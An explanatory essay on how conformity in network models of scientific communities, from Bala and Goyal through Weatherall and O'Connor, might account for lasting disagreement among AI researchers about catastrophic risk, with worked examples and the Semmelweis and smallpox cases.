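# Conformity and stable disagreement about AI risk among researchers

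## The question, and how network models represent a research community

Researchers working on advanced AI disagree about how likely it is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many state their view as a single probability, informally called p(doom). Some put the risk at a small fraction of one per cent, while others think catastrophe is more likely than not. These researchers read largely the same papers and often know one another, so one would expect years of shared evidence to narrow the gap.

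A possible explanation is that researchers want to be right but also prefer to act like the colleagues around them. Where close-knit groups have few links between them, this preference can keep the groups acting differently indefinitely, even though everyone gathers and reports evidence honestly.

The philosophers of science Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, derived this result from a mathematical model of a scientific community. The model belongs to network epistemology, the study of how the pattern of links between people affects what they believe. The paper's historical cases come from medicine, and it does not discuss AI. Applying the result to AI researchers is therefore a conjecture, and whether it holds depends on facts about those researchers that the model takes as given.

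### Disagreement, polarisation and behaviour

Two researchers disagree when they hold different credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A field can disagree in this sense without dividing into camps, for example if its members' estimates are spread evenly from one to ninety per cent.

Polarisation requires subgroups, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman warns in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a recent survey of the field, that the word covers many different concepts. Weatherall and O'Connor use it to mean that two subgroups' beliefs stay different, or move further apart, while they deliberate. When reporting their simulations, they call a network polarised if one subgroup takes one action and another subgroup takes the other.

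Scientific controversies typically resolve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes, but they can go through periods of polarisation first. A survey taken during such a period would find two camps but would not show whether they were about to merge. Polarisation is stable if the camps persist even as evidence keeps arriving.

People may also believe one thing and do another. In the early 1700s Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat living in Turkey, had her young son variolated, which meant putting pus from a smallpox infection into a small scratch so that he would catch a mild case and become immune. Her physician, Charles Maitland, oversaw the procedure. Weatherall and O'Connor recount that when Maitland was back in England, he knew variolation worked but still hesitated to perform it in front of other British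 physicians. A historian who counted only what physicians did would have classed him as a sceptic. Similarly, an AI researcher might privately hold a high p(doom), give a lower figure in public, and spend the working week making models more capable, so neither a survey nor a staff list would necessarily show what that researcher believes.

### Two reasons to conform

People sometimes follow others because others may know something. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person in a queue privately draws three marbles and then announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth, you drew two blues and one red, and the three people before you all said "red". The first person had no one to copy, so they must have drawn at least two reds. Together, your draw and theirs contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. That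 already favours red, and the later announcements add slightly more evidence for it. So you say "red", and everyone behind you does the same by the same reasoning.

Everyone in the queue makes the best use of the information available, and nobody minds standing out, yet the group can settle on the wrong colour even when the marbles drawn, taken together, favoured the right one. Economists call this an information cascade. Zollman reports that groups in laboratory versions of the game largely behave as the theory predicts, although individuals sometimes trust their own draw more than they should, which helps the people after them.

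The other reason to conform is to avoid the disadvantages of standing out. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who around 1951 asked people to make easy visual judgements, such as comparing the lengths of lines, after hearing the rest of their group give an obviously wrong answer. By Weatherall and O'Connor's account, people went along with the group about 30 per cent of the time. Hundreds of later studies found the same tendency, though results vary between cultures and individuals. Since people could easily see the right answer for themselves, they had little to learn from the group, and the natural explanation is that they didn't want to be the odd one out.

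A 1996 follow-up that Weatherall and O'Connor also cite helps to distinguish the two motives. Robert Baron and colleagues told some subjects that the task was important and paid them for correct answers. These subjects conformed less on easy tasks, as one would expect if people conform out of courtesy but stop when accuracy matters. They conformed more on hard tasks, presumably because they were unsure and relied on their peers for information. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is very hard, so either motive could lead AI researchers to conform, and the two look alike from outside.

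The distinction matters because the two kinds of conformity can have opposite effects on a group. In *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, Zollman (2010) studied agents who each receive one private hint about the truth and then repeatedly adopt the majority view among their neighbours. In some settings this made them more reliable, for the reason given by the Condorcet jury theorem. Three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 65 per cent of the time, and eleven such judges about 75 per cent. Copying the majority is a crude way of pooling everyone's hints. Scientists who already share their data have much less to gain from it, since they learn little from a colleague's choice that they haven't learned from the colleague's results. Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists already share their data, and their conformity is the kind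 that Asch observed.

### The basic model

To see what a preference for conformity adds, we need to know how the community behaves without it. The underlying model comes from *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), in which the economists Bala and Goyal studied how people choose between options with unknown payoffs when they can watch the people near them. One application was farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) brought the model into the philosophy of science by treating the farmers as scientists and the crops as rival theories or treatments.

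The community is a network of agents in which linked agents see each other's results. Each agent repeatedly chooses between the same options, and agents learn about an option's success rate only when someone tries it. This is called a bandit problem. In the simplest case there are two options, and the agents do not know which is better. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number.

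Weatherall and O'Connor's main example is the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made the student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands and saw the death rate fall sharply. In this example, action B is washing, action A is not washing, and success is a patient who survives. The real probabilities of success were about 0.97 with washing and 0.9 without, but the model requires only that one action is better and that the evidence, on average, reflects this.

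Each agent's belief about an action is a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates x between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. Roughly, α counts the successes the agent has seen and β the failures. The curve's height at x is proportional to x^(α−1) · (1−x)^(β−1), and the distribution's mean, α/(α+β), is the success rate the agent expects. In the simulations, each α and β starts at a random value between 0 and 4, so the agents begin with different opinions and hold them weakly.

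In every round, each agent picks the action with the higher expected success rate and tries it n times. It then uses Bayes' rule to update on its own results and its neighbours'. If the success rate is x, the probability of s successes in n trials is proportional to x^s · (1−x)^(n−s). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the agent's old beta distribution. The exponents add, so the result is another beta distribution, with the s new successes added to α and the n − s new failures added to β.

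Suppose an agent starts with (α, β) = (2, 2) for action A and (3, 2) for action B. She expects A to succeed half the time and B to succeed 3/5 = 0.6 of the time, so she tries B. She gets five successes in ten trials. Her one neighbour also tries B ten times and gets four. Together they have nine successes and eleven failures, so her belief about B becomes (3 + 9, 2 + 11) = (12, 13), with a mean of 12/25 = 0.48. Neither of them tried A, so her belief about it still has a mean of 0.5, and she switches to A in the next round. If B's true success rate is 0.55, she has abandoned the better action without making a mistake. Twenty trials at that rate give nine or fewer successes about a quarter of the time.

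Bala and Goyal made two simplifying assumptions. Agents never try an action they think inferior just to learn more about it. They also learn from their neighbours' results but not from their neighbours' choices, which rules out the reasoning of the marble queue. The basic model therefore contains neither kind of conformity, because its agents follow only the evidence they can see.

### Why the community agrees, sometimes on the wrong answer

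Such a community almost always ends in agreement. Bala and Goyal (1996) prove this in *Learning from Neighbors*, the working-paper version of the article. The proof assumes a connected network, in which a chain of links joins any two agents. An agent who takes the same action forever sees enough results to learn its true success rate. Suppose that one agent settles permanently on A while a neighbour settles permanently on B. She sees all of the neighbour's results, so she learns B's success rate too, and if it is higher than A's she will not stay with A. So no agent can settle permanently on a worse action than a neighbour's. If both neighbours see each other's results, this applies to each of them, and they must end with equally good actions. Repeating the argument along the chain of links extends it to the whole network.

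So if the two actions have different success rates, everyone ends up choosing the same one. Bala and Goyal call this outcome "social conformism", which is slightly misleading because their agents have no preference for conforming. They proved the result for agents who consider finitely many possible states of the world, and simulations with beta distributions give the same result. Weatherall and O'Connor ran the model without any preference for conformity, on random networks of ten agents, with B succeeding 55 per cent of the time. Every run ended in consensus, and the consensus was correct in 96 per cent of runs.

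The remaining 4 per cent arise because evidence about B arrives only while somebody is trying B. The agent in the worked example gave up on B with an estimate of 0.48. If everyone she is linked to also gives up, no new results on B reach her and her estimate stays at 0.48. Her estimate of A settles near its true value of 0.5, so she has no reason to go back to B. An unlucky run of results on A might still send someone back, but this becomes very unlikely as trials of A accumulate. In any finite group, early bad luck can therefore lead everyone to abandon the better action.

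Bala and Goyal show that whether a larger community is safe from this depends on who observes whom. They imagine infinitely many agents in a line, each of whom sees the results of the person on either side and of a "Royal Family" of five people whom everybody sees. All the agents start out mildly in favour of the better action, so they all try it in the first round. Suppose that, by chance, all five royals fail. Every agent then sees five failures from the royals and at most three successes from themselves and their neighbours. That surplus of at least two failures is enough to overturn a mild preference, so the whole society switches to the worse action and never learns otherwise. If the better action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the chance of this is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 per cent. Without the Royal Family the chance is zero, because somewhere along an infinite line some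 people will always get local results good enough for them to continue with the better action, and it spreads from them.

In the laboratory, people behave somewhat like the model's agents. Choi, Goyal and colleagues, in *Learning in Networks*, gave each subject a private signal, then let them repeatedly see their neighbours' guesses and revise their own. A network with a Royal Family was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than the other networks they tested. The subjects saw guesses, whereas the model's agents see results, so the experiment supports the general worry about very visible people more than the exact mechanism.

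### The Zollman effect

In the Royal Family example, extra links make a community less reliable. Zollman asked whether the same is true of small groups without celebrities, starting with a case of four medical researchers. They know how well the old treatment works but are unsure whether a new one is better. Their credences that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two with credences above one half will test it. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests give slightly discouraging results, each of which had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four researchers learn both results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so nobody tests the treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result,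 her credence would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another test that might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated three kinds of network: a cycle, in which agents form a ring and see only the agent on each side; a wheel, which is a cycle with one agent linked to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone. Over 10,000 runs for each size and shape, the cycle found the better action most often and the complete network least often. He also tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted success better than any other common measure of network structure, and denser networks did worse. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

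The mechanism is the same as in the four-researcher case. In a dense network, a run of bad results reaches everyone at once and can lead them all to abandon the better action. In a sparse network, the bad results stay local, and a few agents elsewhere keep taking the better action long enough to show that it is better. Good results also spread slowly in sparse networks, so sparse groups took much longer to reach the right answer.

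It is doubtful how far this carries over to real science. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, named the "Zollman effect" and defined it as the gap between the success rates of the cycle and the complete network. Zollman had set B's success rate at 50.1 per cent, barely above A's. With six agents and 1,000 trials per round, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the gap shrinks to about two percentage points when B succeeds 51 per cent of the time and is effectively zero from 53 per cent upwards. It grows when agents run fewer trials per round and so have noisier data. The effect occurs when few people study a hard problem with little evidence, and they advise against cutting links as a general policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that dense networks can do better than sparse ones if something else, such as a little caution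 before dropping a theory, keeps several options under study for a while. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) also finds that density can help or hurt in a different family of models, where fully Bayesian agents learn from each other's choices.

AI risk looks like a hard problem by these standards, because informative evidence is scarce and researchers cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe. A tightly connected field might well settle on an answer too early. But that would produce agreement, possibly on the wrong answer, and would not explain why researchers still disagree about AI risk.

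### Why the basic model cannot hold a split

The basic model produces only temporary splits. Every population in Zollman's simulations eventually converged. Sparse links slow convergence, and can slow it a great deal when starting opinions are also very firm, so such a community might contain two groups doing different things for a long time.

Clustering makes differences last longer, within limits. Choi and colleagues found that diverse beliefs were more likely to persist in a network built from distinct groups. Bala and Goyal found that two actions can coexist more easily when agents along the boundary have more links to their own side than to the other, but in their model this holds only if both actions are equally good. In a later paper, *Conformism and Diversity Under Social Learning* (2001), Bala and Goyal concluded that the prospects for diversity depend on how people interact and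 how much their preferences differ.

The most favourable case for a lasting split is what Weatherall and O'Connor call a clumpy network. It consists of two cliques, groups whose members are all linked to one another, joined by a single link. Suppose one clique has settled on A and the other on B. The member of the A clique who has the link to the B clique, called the bridge agent, sees every result her contact there obtains. Her estimate of B rises towards its true value, and when it passes her estimate of A, she switches. The rest of her clique then see her try B in every round and do slightly better than they do with A, so they switch too, one after another, and the split ends. The split can last only if something stops the bridge agent from acting on the results she sees.

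## How a preference for conformity can lock in a split

Weatherall and O'Connor change only the payoff in the basic model. It now depends on both how often the agent expects an action to succeed and how well the action matches what her neighbours are doing. Agents still report results honestly, update by Bayes' rule and pick the action with the higher expected payoff.

### The switching rule

Suppose that in the last round, a of an agent's neighbours took action A and b of them took action B. Let m_A and m_B be the success rates she expects from the two actions, which are the means of her beta distributions. Her expected payoffs are:

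payoff from A = k(a − b) + m_A

payoff from B = k(b − a) + m_B

The conformity parameter k is zero or positive, and the basic model is the case k = 0. A researcher's payoff rises by k for each neighbour whose action she matches and falls by k for each one she doesn't. Matching a neighbour instead of disagreeing therefore raises her payoff by 2k, on the same scale as the success rates. With k = 0.01, she would accept a success rate up to two percentage points lower to avoid disagreeing with one neighbour.

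She chooses A when k(a − b) + m_A is larger than k(b − a) + m_B. Collecting the k terms on one side gives:

2k(a − b) > m_B − m_A

The left side is the social pressure to do A, and the right side is how much better she thinks B is. If she has seen enough results to know both true success rates, the right side equals ε. So an agent who knows that B is better still does A whenever 2k(a − b) > ε.

When her neighbours are evenly divided, a − b is zero and the pressure vanishes. She then follows the evidence, however large k is.

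Each agent expects her neighbours to repeat their last action. As in the basic model, she does not treat their choices as evidence about the actions. Conformity therefore affects her beliefs only indirectly, by influencing her own action, which determines which results she and her neighbours see.

### What stops the bridge agent

Suppose a clumpy network has two cliques of six, one settled on A and the other on B, and B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so ε = 0.05. The bridge agent in the A clique has five neighbours doing A and one doing B, so a − b = 4. She stays with A when 8k > 0.05, that is, when k > 0.00625. This threshold is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula.

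The bridge agent keeps seeing results from both actions, so her estimates settle near 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B. If k is 0.01, which is above the threshold, A is worth 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 to her and B is worth −0.04 + 0.55 = 0.51, so she stays with A. If k is 0.005, which is below it, A is worth 0.52 and B is worth 0.53, so she switches to B.

Her choice determines whether her whole clique switches. If she switches to B, each of her five colleagues has four neighbours doing A and one doing B, a difference of three instead of four, so it takes less evidence to move them than it took to move her. They start seeing results on B and switch once they have seen enough, and each switch reduces the evidence needed for the next.

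If she stays, nobody else in the clique ever sees a result on B, because she tries only A and can't pass on what she has seen in the other clique. Her colleagues' estimate of A settles near 0.50, while their estimate of B stays where it was when they last saw someone try it, perhaps at 0.48, so they go on thinking A is better. The two cliques still differ in belief and action, even though everyone has reported every result truthfully.

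The B clique, on the other side of the bridge, does not need conformity to keep choosing B. Its bridge agent sees results from both actions, and the evidence favours B, as do five of her six neighbours.

A threshold of 0.00625 is low, because at that value avoiding disagreement with one colleague is worth only 1.25 percentage points of success. A bridge agent with one outside contact and c − 1 colleagues in a clique of c does not switch when k is above ε/(2(c − 2)). This threshold falls from 0.025 for a clique of three to about 0.0014 for a clique of twenty, so a weaker preference for conformity is enough to maintain the split in a larger clique.

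More outside contacts raise the threshold. If the bridge agent in a clique of six has three contacts in the B group instead of one, a − b falls from four to two and the threshold doubles to 0.0125. With five outside contacts, her neighbours are evenly divided, and no value of k can keep her on her clique's side.

### Counting heads or counting shares

The result depends on clique size partly because the formula makes pressure proportional to the number of neighbours, so a hundred colleagues exert twenty times the pressure of five. The philosophers Fazelpour and Steel object in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* that psychologists have found no such proportional relationship, and that beyond a certain size a larger majority seems to add little pressure.

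In their own model of conformity, an agent's payoff from an action is a weighted average of the success rate she expects and the fraction of her neighbourhood, herself included, that took the action in the last round. They too found that groups did worse as the weight on conformity rose. They ran this model on complete networks of ten agents, so it supports the claim that conformity is generally harmful more than it supports the clumpy-network result.

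Weatherall and O'Connor anticipated part of the objection. They reran their simulations with the percentage of neighbours instead of the number and got essentially the same results after rescaling k. But their main simulations used ten agents, and the two measures give very different thresholds for large groups. If k multiplies the difference in shares, the bridge agent in a clique of six stays with A when k is above 0.0375. In a clique of a hundred, the threshold falls only to about 0.026, compared with about 0.0003 if k multiplies the difference in numbers. With shares, then, a large organisation is only slightly better than a small team at keeping its members in agreement, and a weak preference for conformity may not be enough in either.

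### Five ways a community can settle

Without conformity, everyone in a community ends up doing the same thing and believing in it. When people prefer to conform, they can act against their beliefs, and Weatherall and O'Connor sort the stable results into five kinds.

| Outcome | What people do | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | Everyone does B | Everyone thinks B is better |
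| Correct with disagreement | Everyone does B | Some think A is better |
| Incorrect consensus | Everyone does A | Everyone thinks A is better |
| Incorrect with disagreement | Everyone does A | Some think B is better |
| Polarisation | One subgroup does A, another does B | Beliefs usually differ between the subgroups, with some hidden dissenters |

These outcomes are stable only in practice, because results are random and a long enough run of misleading ones could always lead someone to switch.

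Hidden disagreement lasts because the dissenters never test their opinions. Someone who privately favours B in a group that does A produces results only on A, so she neither convinces her colleagues nor finds out whether she is wrong. The same is true of someone who wrongly favours A in a group that does B.

A whole subgroup can keep taking the worse action even when all its members know it is worse. Suppose six agents form a clique that does A, and each has one contact in a larger population that does B. All six see results on both actions and learn the true success rates. But each has five neighbours doing A and one doing B, the same as the bridge agent, so above the same threshold none of them switches. If all six switched together, they would succeed more often and each would agree with six neighbours instead of five. But each expects the others to do what they did last time, so none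 of them wants to switch first.

A survey of private beliefs would find no disagreement between this clique and its neighbours, although a record of their actions would show a complete split. In the ordinary clumpy network, the survey and the record would both show a split, except that the bridge agent shares one clique's beliefs but acts like the other.

### Which networks cannot stay split

A preference for conformity can produce a lasting split only if the shape of the network allows it, and three of the standard shapes do not.

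In a cycle, where a stretch of agents doing A meets a stretch doing B, the agent on the border has one neighbour doing each, so the pressures to conform cancel and she follows the evidence. She sees results on both actions, learns that B is better and switches to it. The next agent is then on the border, and B spreads around the cycle until nobody is doing A. A lone agent doing B between two neighbours doing A may switch to A before this can start, but then the group agrees on A and there is still no split.

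In a complete network, everyone sees every result and so learns both success rates. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that everyone is also under the same pressure to conform. Strictly, the pressures differ slightly because people do not count themselves among their neighbours, but this difference also works against a split. Suppose six of ten agents do A and four do B. An agent doing A has five neighbours doing A and four doing B, a surplus of one for A. An agent doing B has six neighbours doing A and three doing B, a surplus of three for A. If a surplus of one is enough to keep agents on A, a surplus of three is enough to make the others switch to it. If a surplus of one is too little, the agents doing A will switch to B. Either way somebody switches, and the same reasoning applies to any other division of the group.

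For the wheel, the paper states that polarisation is never stable but does not spell out why. The formula gives a short proof. Call the central agent the hub, and consider two neighbouring agents on the rim, one doing A and one doing B, who both know the true success rates:

- If the hub does B, the agent doing A has at least two of her three neighbours doing B. Pressure and evidence both push her to switch.
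- If the hub does A, the agent doing A has a surplus of at most one neighbour on A, so she stays only if 2k is greater than ε. The agent doing B has a surplus of at least one neighbour on A, so she stays only if 2k is less than ε. Both conditions cannot hold, so one of the two must move.

A hub that disagrees with the entire rim cannot last either, by similar arithmetic.

A split can last in a clumpy network because each bridge agent has far more neighbours in her own clique than in the other. Conformity therefore pulls the bridge agents on either side in opposite directions. A lasting split needs people who can see what the other group finds but still spend most of their time with their own group.

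### What the simulations found

The formula shows when an existing split can hold, but not how often splits form. To find that out, Weatherall and O'Connor ran simulations, mostly with ten agents. B's success rate was 51, 55, 60 or 70 per cent, and agents ran between 1 and 100 trials per round. They ran each combination of settings 1,024 times, for 10,000 rounds each time, and most communities had settled well before the thousandth round.

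The main results come from random networks, in which each possible link exists with a probability of one half. Each setting had over 10,000 runs. B succeeded 55 per cent of the time, and each agent made five trials per round. At k = 0.0005, everyone ended up doing B in 96 per cent of runs, the same as with no conformity. At k = 0.1, everyone ended up doing B in only 55 per cent of runs, and everyone did A in 44 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent were polarised.

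The switching rule explains why these two values of k give different results. At k = 0.0005, even nine neighbours who all do A exert a pressure of only 0.009, far below the true difference of 0.05, so no agent who knows the truth will act against it. At k = 0.1, a surplus of one neighbour exerts a pressure of 0.2, four times the true difference, so an agent will follow even a bare majority of her neighbours against what she knows. That is a very strong preference for conformity, and Weatherall and O'Connor do not estimate k for any real community. The fall from 96 to 55 per cent shows the effect of conformity when it dominates, which may be larger than its effect among scientists.

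On an ordinary random network, strong conformity usually produces false agreement and hardly ever a visible split. At k = 0.1, everyone took the same action in 99 per cent of runs, but in only about 16 per cent did everyone also believe it was the right one. In the other 83 per cent or so, everyone acted alike while some members privately thought the group was doing the wrong thing.

#### Getting the right answer by luck

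Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that, with strong conformity, the agents are playing something close to a pure coordination game, in which all that matters is doing the same as everyone else. Starting opinions are random, so the group is about as likely to settle on A as on B, and 55 per cent is not much better than chance.

They tested this by adding more actions. One action succeeded 55 per cent of the time, and all the others succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Groups settling at random would find the best of three actions about 33 per cent of the time, the best of four 25 per cent and the best of five 20 per cent. At k = 0.5, the groups found it in 34, 25 and 19 per cent of runs. Without conformity, they found the best of five actions more than 88 per cent of the time. Scientists often have more than two hypotheses to choose from, so the two-action results may understate the harm from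 conformity.

Conformity did less harm when B was much better than A. People then got misleading results less often, and they had more to gain by not conforming.

Conformity also had benefits, because it could speed up the spread of B. Suppose three agents are in a line, where the first favours B and the other two favour A. The middle agent sees the first one's results and eventually switches. The third agent may then follow at once because her only neighbour now does B, whereas without conformity she would wait until the middle agent's results had convinced her. In cycles, raising k sometimes cut the time needed for everyone to adopt B by a quarter or more, with little effect on how often they all adopted it.

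#### How often groups split

On clumpy networks, once k was large enough, between 25 and 50 per cent of runs ended in polarisation, compared with about 1 per cent on random networks. Weatherall and O'Connor note that the cliques settle almost independently of each other, which would produce roughly the range they found. If two cliques each independently settle on B with probability p, they end up on different actions with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50 per cent when each clique is right half the time, and about 25 per cent when each is right 85 per cent of the time.

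On this reading, the split begins when each clique reaches its own agreement early, on little evidence, rather than with a quarrel between the cliques. The preference for conformity then preserves any difference that happens to result.

Polarisation on clumpy networks was more common when the two actions had similar success rates and when agents ran few trials per round. For moderate values of k, the threshold partly explains this, since a smaller ε makes it easier for conformity to keep the bridge agent on its clique's action. The threshold cannot explain it at k = 0.1, because the pressure on the bridge agent in a clique of five is 0.6 there, three times the largest difference in success rates that the simulations used. Presumably a clear advantage for B matters earlier, by making it more likely that both cliques settle on B. Larger samples would help in the same way.

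Clumpy networks are an extreme case, but splits also occur on more realistic ones. Many real social networks are "small worlds", where people cluster in tight groups but a few long-range links keep everyone within a few steps of everyone else. To build such networks, Weatherall and O'Connor placed 50 agents in a ring, linked each to her nearest neighbours, and then redirected between 5 and 20 per cent of the links at random. They varied the average number of links per agent from 4 to 16. Polarisation was high overall, and highest when agents had few links, because the sparser networks contained more cliques. Some networks settled slowly, so they extended a sample of the runs to 100,000 rounds, and the proportions did not change.

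Zollman found that sparse networks are more reliable, but when people also want to conform, sparse links can leave a community in separate groups that never settle on the same action. The outcome depends on whether the missing links leave cliques behind. A cycle is very sparse but has no cliques, and it was the best network for conformists.

At k = 0.1, with ten agents and B succeeding 55 per cent of the time, everyone ended up doing B in 87 per cent of runs on the cycle but only 57 per cent on the wheel. The wheel did worse because the agent at its hub, though best placed to influence the others, is also influenced by all nine of them and so is the least free to act on what she knows. (In 2023, Weatherall and O'Connor corrected an error in the charts for this comparison.) At k = 0.0005, the shape of the network made little difference, although the complete network did slightly worse because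 of the Zollman effect.

This result depends heavily on a few assumptions, including that agents never try an unpopular action at random and that they conform to exactly the people whose results they see.

### Semmelweis and smallpox

Weatherall and O'Connor call their finding a "how-possibly" result, meaning that it shows conformity could produce a lasting split in a real scientific community, not that it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think abstract models of this kind need checking against data before we can learn anything from them about actual science. Weatherall and O'Connor use two medical cases as illustrations, and they say they cannot know whether conformity was the cause in either.

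In their account, Semmelweis's peers were offended by the suggestion that their hands were dirty, found his theory of "cadaverous particles" hard to reconcile with what they knew about disease, and rejected hand washing although it clearly worked. A desire to do as other physicians did would have made rejection easier. *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists*, a popular version of the argument in Behavioral Scientist, is firmer about the role of conformity and describes the gentlemen of Vienna as unwilling to go outside the norm.

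The paper offers two other explanations. Physicians may have been so sure that hand washing could not matter that even good evidence left them unconvinced. Or they may have thought Semmelweis was a quack and discounted his data. This kind of distrust can divide a community even without conformity.

A simpler possibility is that the early evidence looked weak. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) reports that the first published figures covered only the last seven months of 1847. Even with hand washing, about 3 per cent of mothers in Semmelweis's clinic died, compared with 1 per cent in the midwives' clinic next door. One patient with an infected tumour had set off a series of deaths because staff were not yet washing their hands between examinations. In 1848 the death rate was about 1.3 per cent in both clinics,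 but Semmelweis did not publish those figures until 1861.

Deaths had also begun to fall before hand washing started. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* reanalyses the monthly records and puts mortality in Semmelweis's clinic at 11.3 per cent up to October 1846 and 4.9 per cent over the next five months, still without hand washing. His superior, Johann Klein, was wrong to attribute the later improvement to natural variation, but the explanation was not absurd.

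Lynøe and colleagues still blame the resistance mainly on the authority of eminent professors, which is a social explanation but not quite the model's. They also report that many clinicians in Europe who rejected Semmelweis's theory adopted his chlorine washing anyway. This fits the model badly, because in its terms these physicians were doing B.

The smallpox case is a closer match, because Charles Maitland did know that variolation worked. When Lady Mary asked him to inoculate her three-year-old daughter in London in 1721, he went ahead only with two witnesses from the Royal College of Physicians (Weiss and Esparza, 2015, *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*). Like the bridge agent, he had learned something elsewhere that his own circle did not accept, but he eventually acted on it and she did not.

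Weatherall and O'Connor also credit conformity for the later spread of variolation. Princess Caroline, the wife of the future George II, had two of her daughters variolated in 1722, and the nobility followed her example. Caroline resembles the hub of a wheel, except that her rank shielded her from pressure to conform. The model has no agents like her, who influence others without being influenced in return.

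She had also seen new evidence. Weiss and Esparza report that she decided after two trials, one on condemned prisoners who had been promised freedom if they survived, and one on orphans. She had more pressing reasons to act than an obstetrician had to wash his hands, since smallpox was spreading through London and her own children were at risk. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that such personal stakes help people break with their peers, and that false beliefs last longer when they do the believer little harm.

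Even the example set by royalty had limited influence. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* reports only 857 variolations in all of Great Britain from 1721 to 1727, and 37 in 1728.

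## Which assumptions the result depends on

In the model, a split lasts because nobody in the clique doing A acts on the evidence for B. The bridge agent has seen that evidence but always gives way to her colleagues, and her colleagues never see it. Changing either assumption can end the split or change what kind it is.

### If people sometimes act on belief alone

Weatherall and O'Connor ran a version in which each agent has a small chance each round of ignoring her neighbours and doing whatever she believes is better. When this chance was low, clumpy and small-world networks still polarised. As it rose, splits became rarer and groups more often reached accurate beliefs.

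The split ends in two steps. First, the bridge agent occasionally tries B, so her colleagues see results on it and slowly learn that it is better. Then several of them happen to try B in the same round, and the others see enough neighbours doing B to follow.

Weatherall and O'Connor don't say how high the chance of acting on belief alone has to be, but the switching rule allows a rough estimate. Suppose everyone in the clique of six has learned that B is better, with ε = 0.05. At k = 0.01, if two of them try B in the same round, the rest follow within a few rounds. If each acts on belief alone in 1 per cent of rounds, this happens about once in 680 rounds. At k = 0.1, three have to try B together, which happens about once in 51,000 rounds. The simulations lasted 10,000 rounds, so most splits at this k would outlast them. Raising the chance from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the wait at k = 0.1 to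 about 450 rounds.

The B clique is unlikely to switch away from B, because its members believe in B and keep doing it when they ignore their neighbours.

On complete networks, high conformity combined with this kind of independence sometimes improved behaviour. Agents in a complete network without conformity can all abandon the better action after a run of bad luck. When agents conformed, some kept minority beliefs for longer and occasionally acted on them, so the better action was tested more often.

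### If people share opinions instead of data

Outside science, people mostly hear one another's opinions and never see the data. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled this with an imaginary community of Romans debating whether Caesar or Pompeia is better qualified for office. In each round, one randomly chosen citizen gets a piece of private evidence and then publicly names a candidate. The whole community hears her, but she wants to agree only with her neighbours. Her payoff from declaring for candidate x is:

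U(x) = αP(x) + (1 − α)N(x)

Here P(x) is the probability she gives to x being the better candidate, N(x) is the share of her neighbours who have declared for x, and α is the weight she puts on the truth. This weight varies from person to person between 0 and 1, and nobody knows anyone else's.

When all her neighbours have declared for Caesar, she declares for Pompeia only if 2αP(Pompeia) is greater than 1. With α = 0.6, she must be more than 83 per cent sure. With α below 0.5, she never declares for Pompeia. Her listeners understand this, so they treat a lone dissent as strong evidence and learn almost nothing when someone agrees with unanimous neighbours.

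Mohseni and Williams prove that such a community ends up believing the truth and declaring it, whatever the shape of the network. Let q be the probability that the community assigns to the true answer based only on the declarations it has heard. The proof uses the ratio (1 − q)/q, which is 1 when the community is undecided and 0 when it is certain of the truth. Bayes' rule implies that the expected value of this ratio after the next declaration equals its present value. Because the ratio also cannot fall below zero, it must eventually settle. It cannot settle on certainty in the wrong answer, because the ratio would then be infinite and its average could not stay where it started. It also cannot settle anywhere in between while declarations still carry information, so it must settle at 0.

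Declarations keep carrying information because of two conditions:

- Private evidence is unbounded, meaning that a piece of evidence can occasionally be strong enough to outweigh any public belief short of certainty.
- Some people may care almost entirely about the truth, so there is always a chance that the person who gets such evidence will speak up.

Once the community is confident of the truth, a run of truth-minded speakers will eventually lead everyone to declare it, and from then on nobody has a reason to leave the consensus.

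This last step seems to need new people to keep arriving. Weatherall and O'Connor note that in the version they read, a random newcomer replaces each agent after she speaks. If the same people stayed for ever, the payoff formula would allow a lasting split. For example, if two cliques of six are joined by one link, a bridge agent who is certain that her clique is wrong still sides with it if her α is below 0.4, and her colleagues always side with it if theirs are below 0.5. This is an inference from the formula and does not appear in the paper.

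So the theorem and the polarisation result conflict less than they seem to. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents all have the same k, and when k is above the threshold, none of them will ever stop conforming. Mohseni and Williams assume that someone eventually will. *Conformity Concerns* is an economic model in which people worry about what their choices reveal about their preferences. Once that worry is strong enough, learning stops because people's choices no longer depend on what they privately know.

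The proof also doesn't establish how long the community will take. In simulations of 100 turns with up to 20 agents, Mohseni and Williams found that a star, in which everyone else's only link is to one central person, always did worst. The circle, or cycle, did best.

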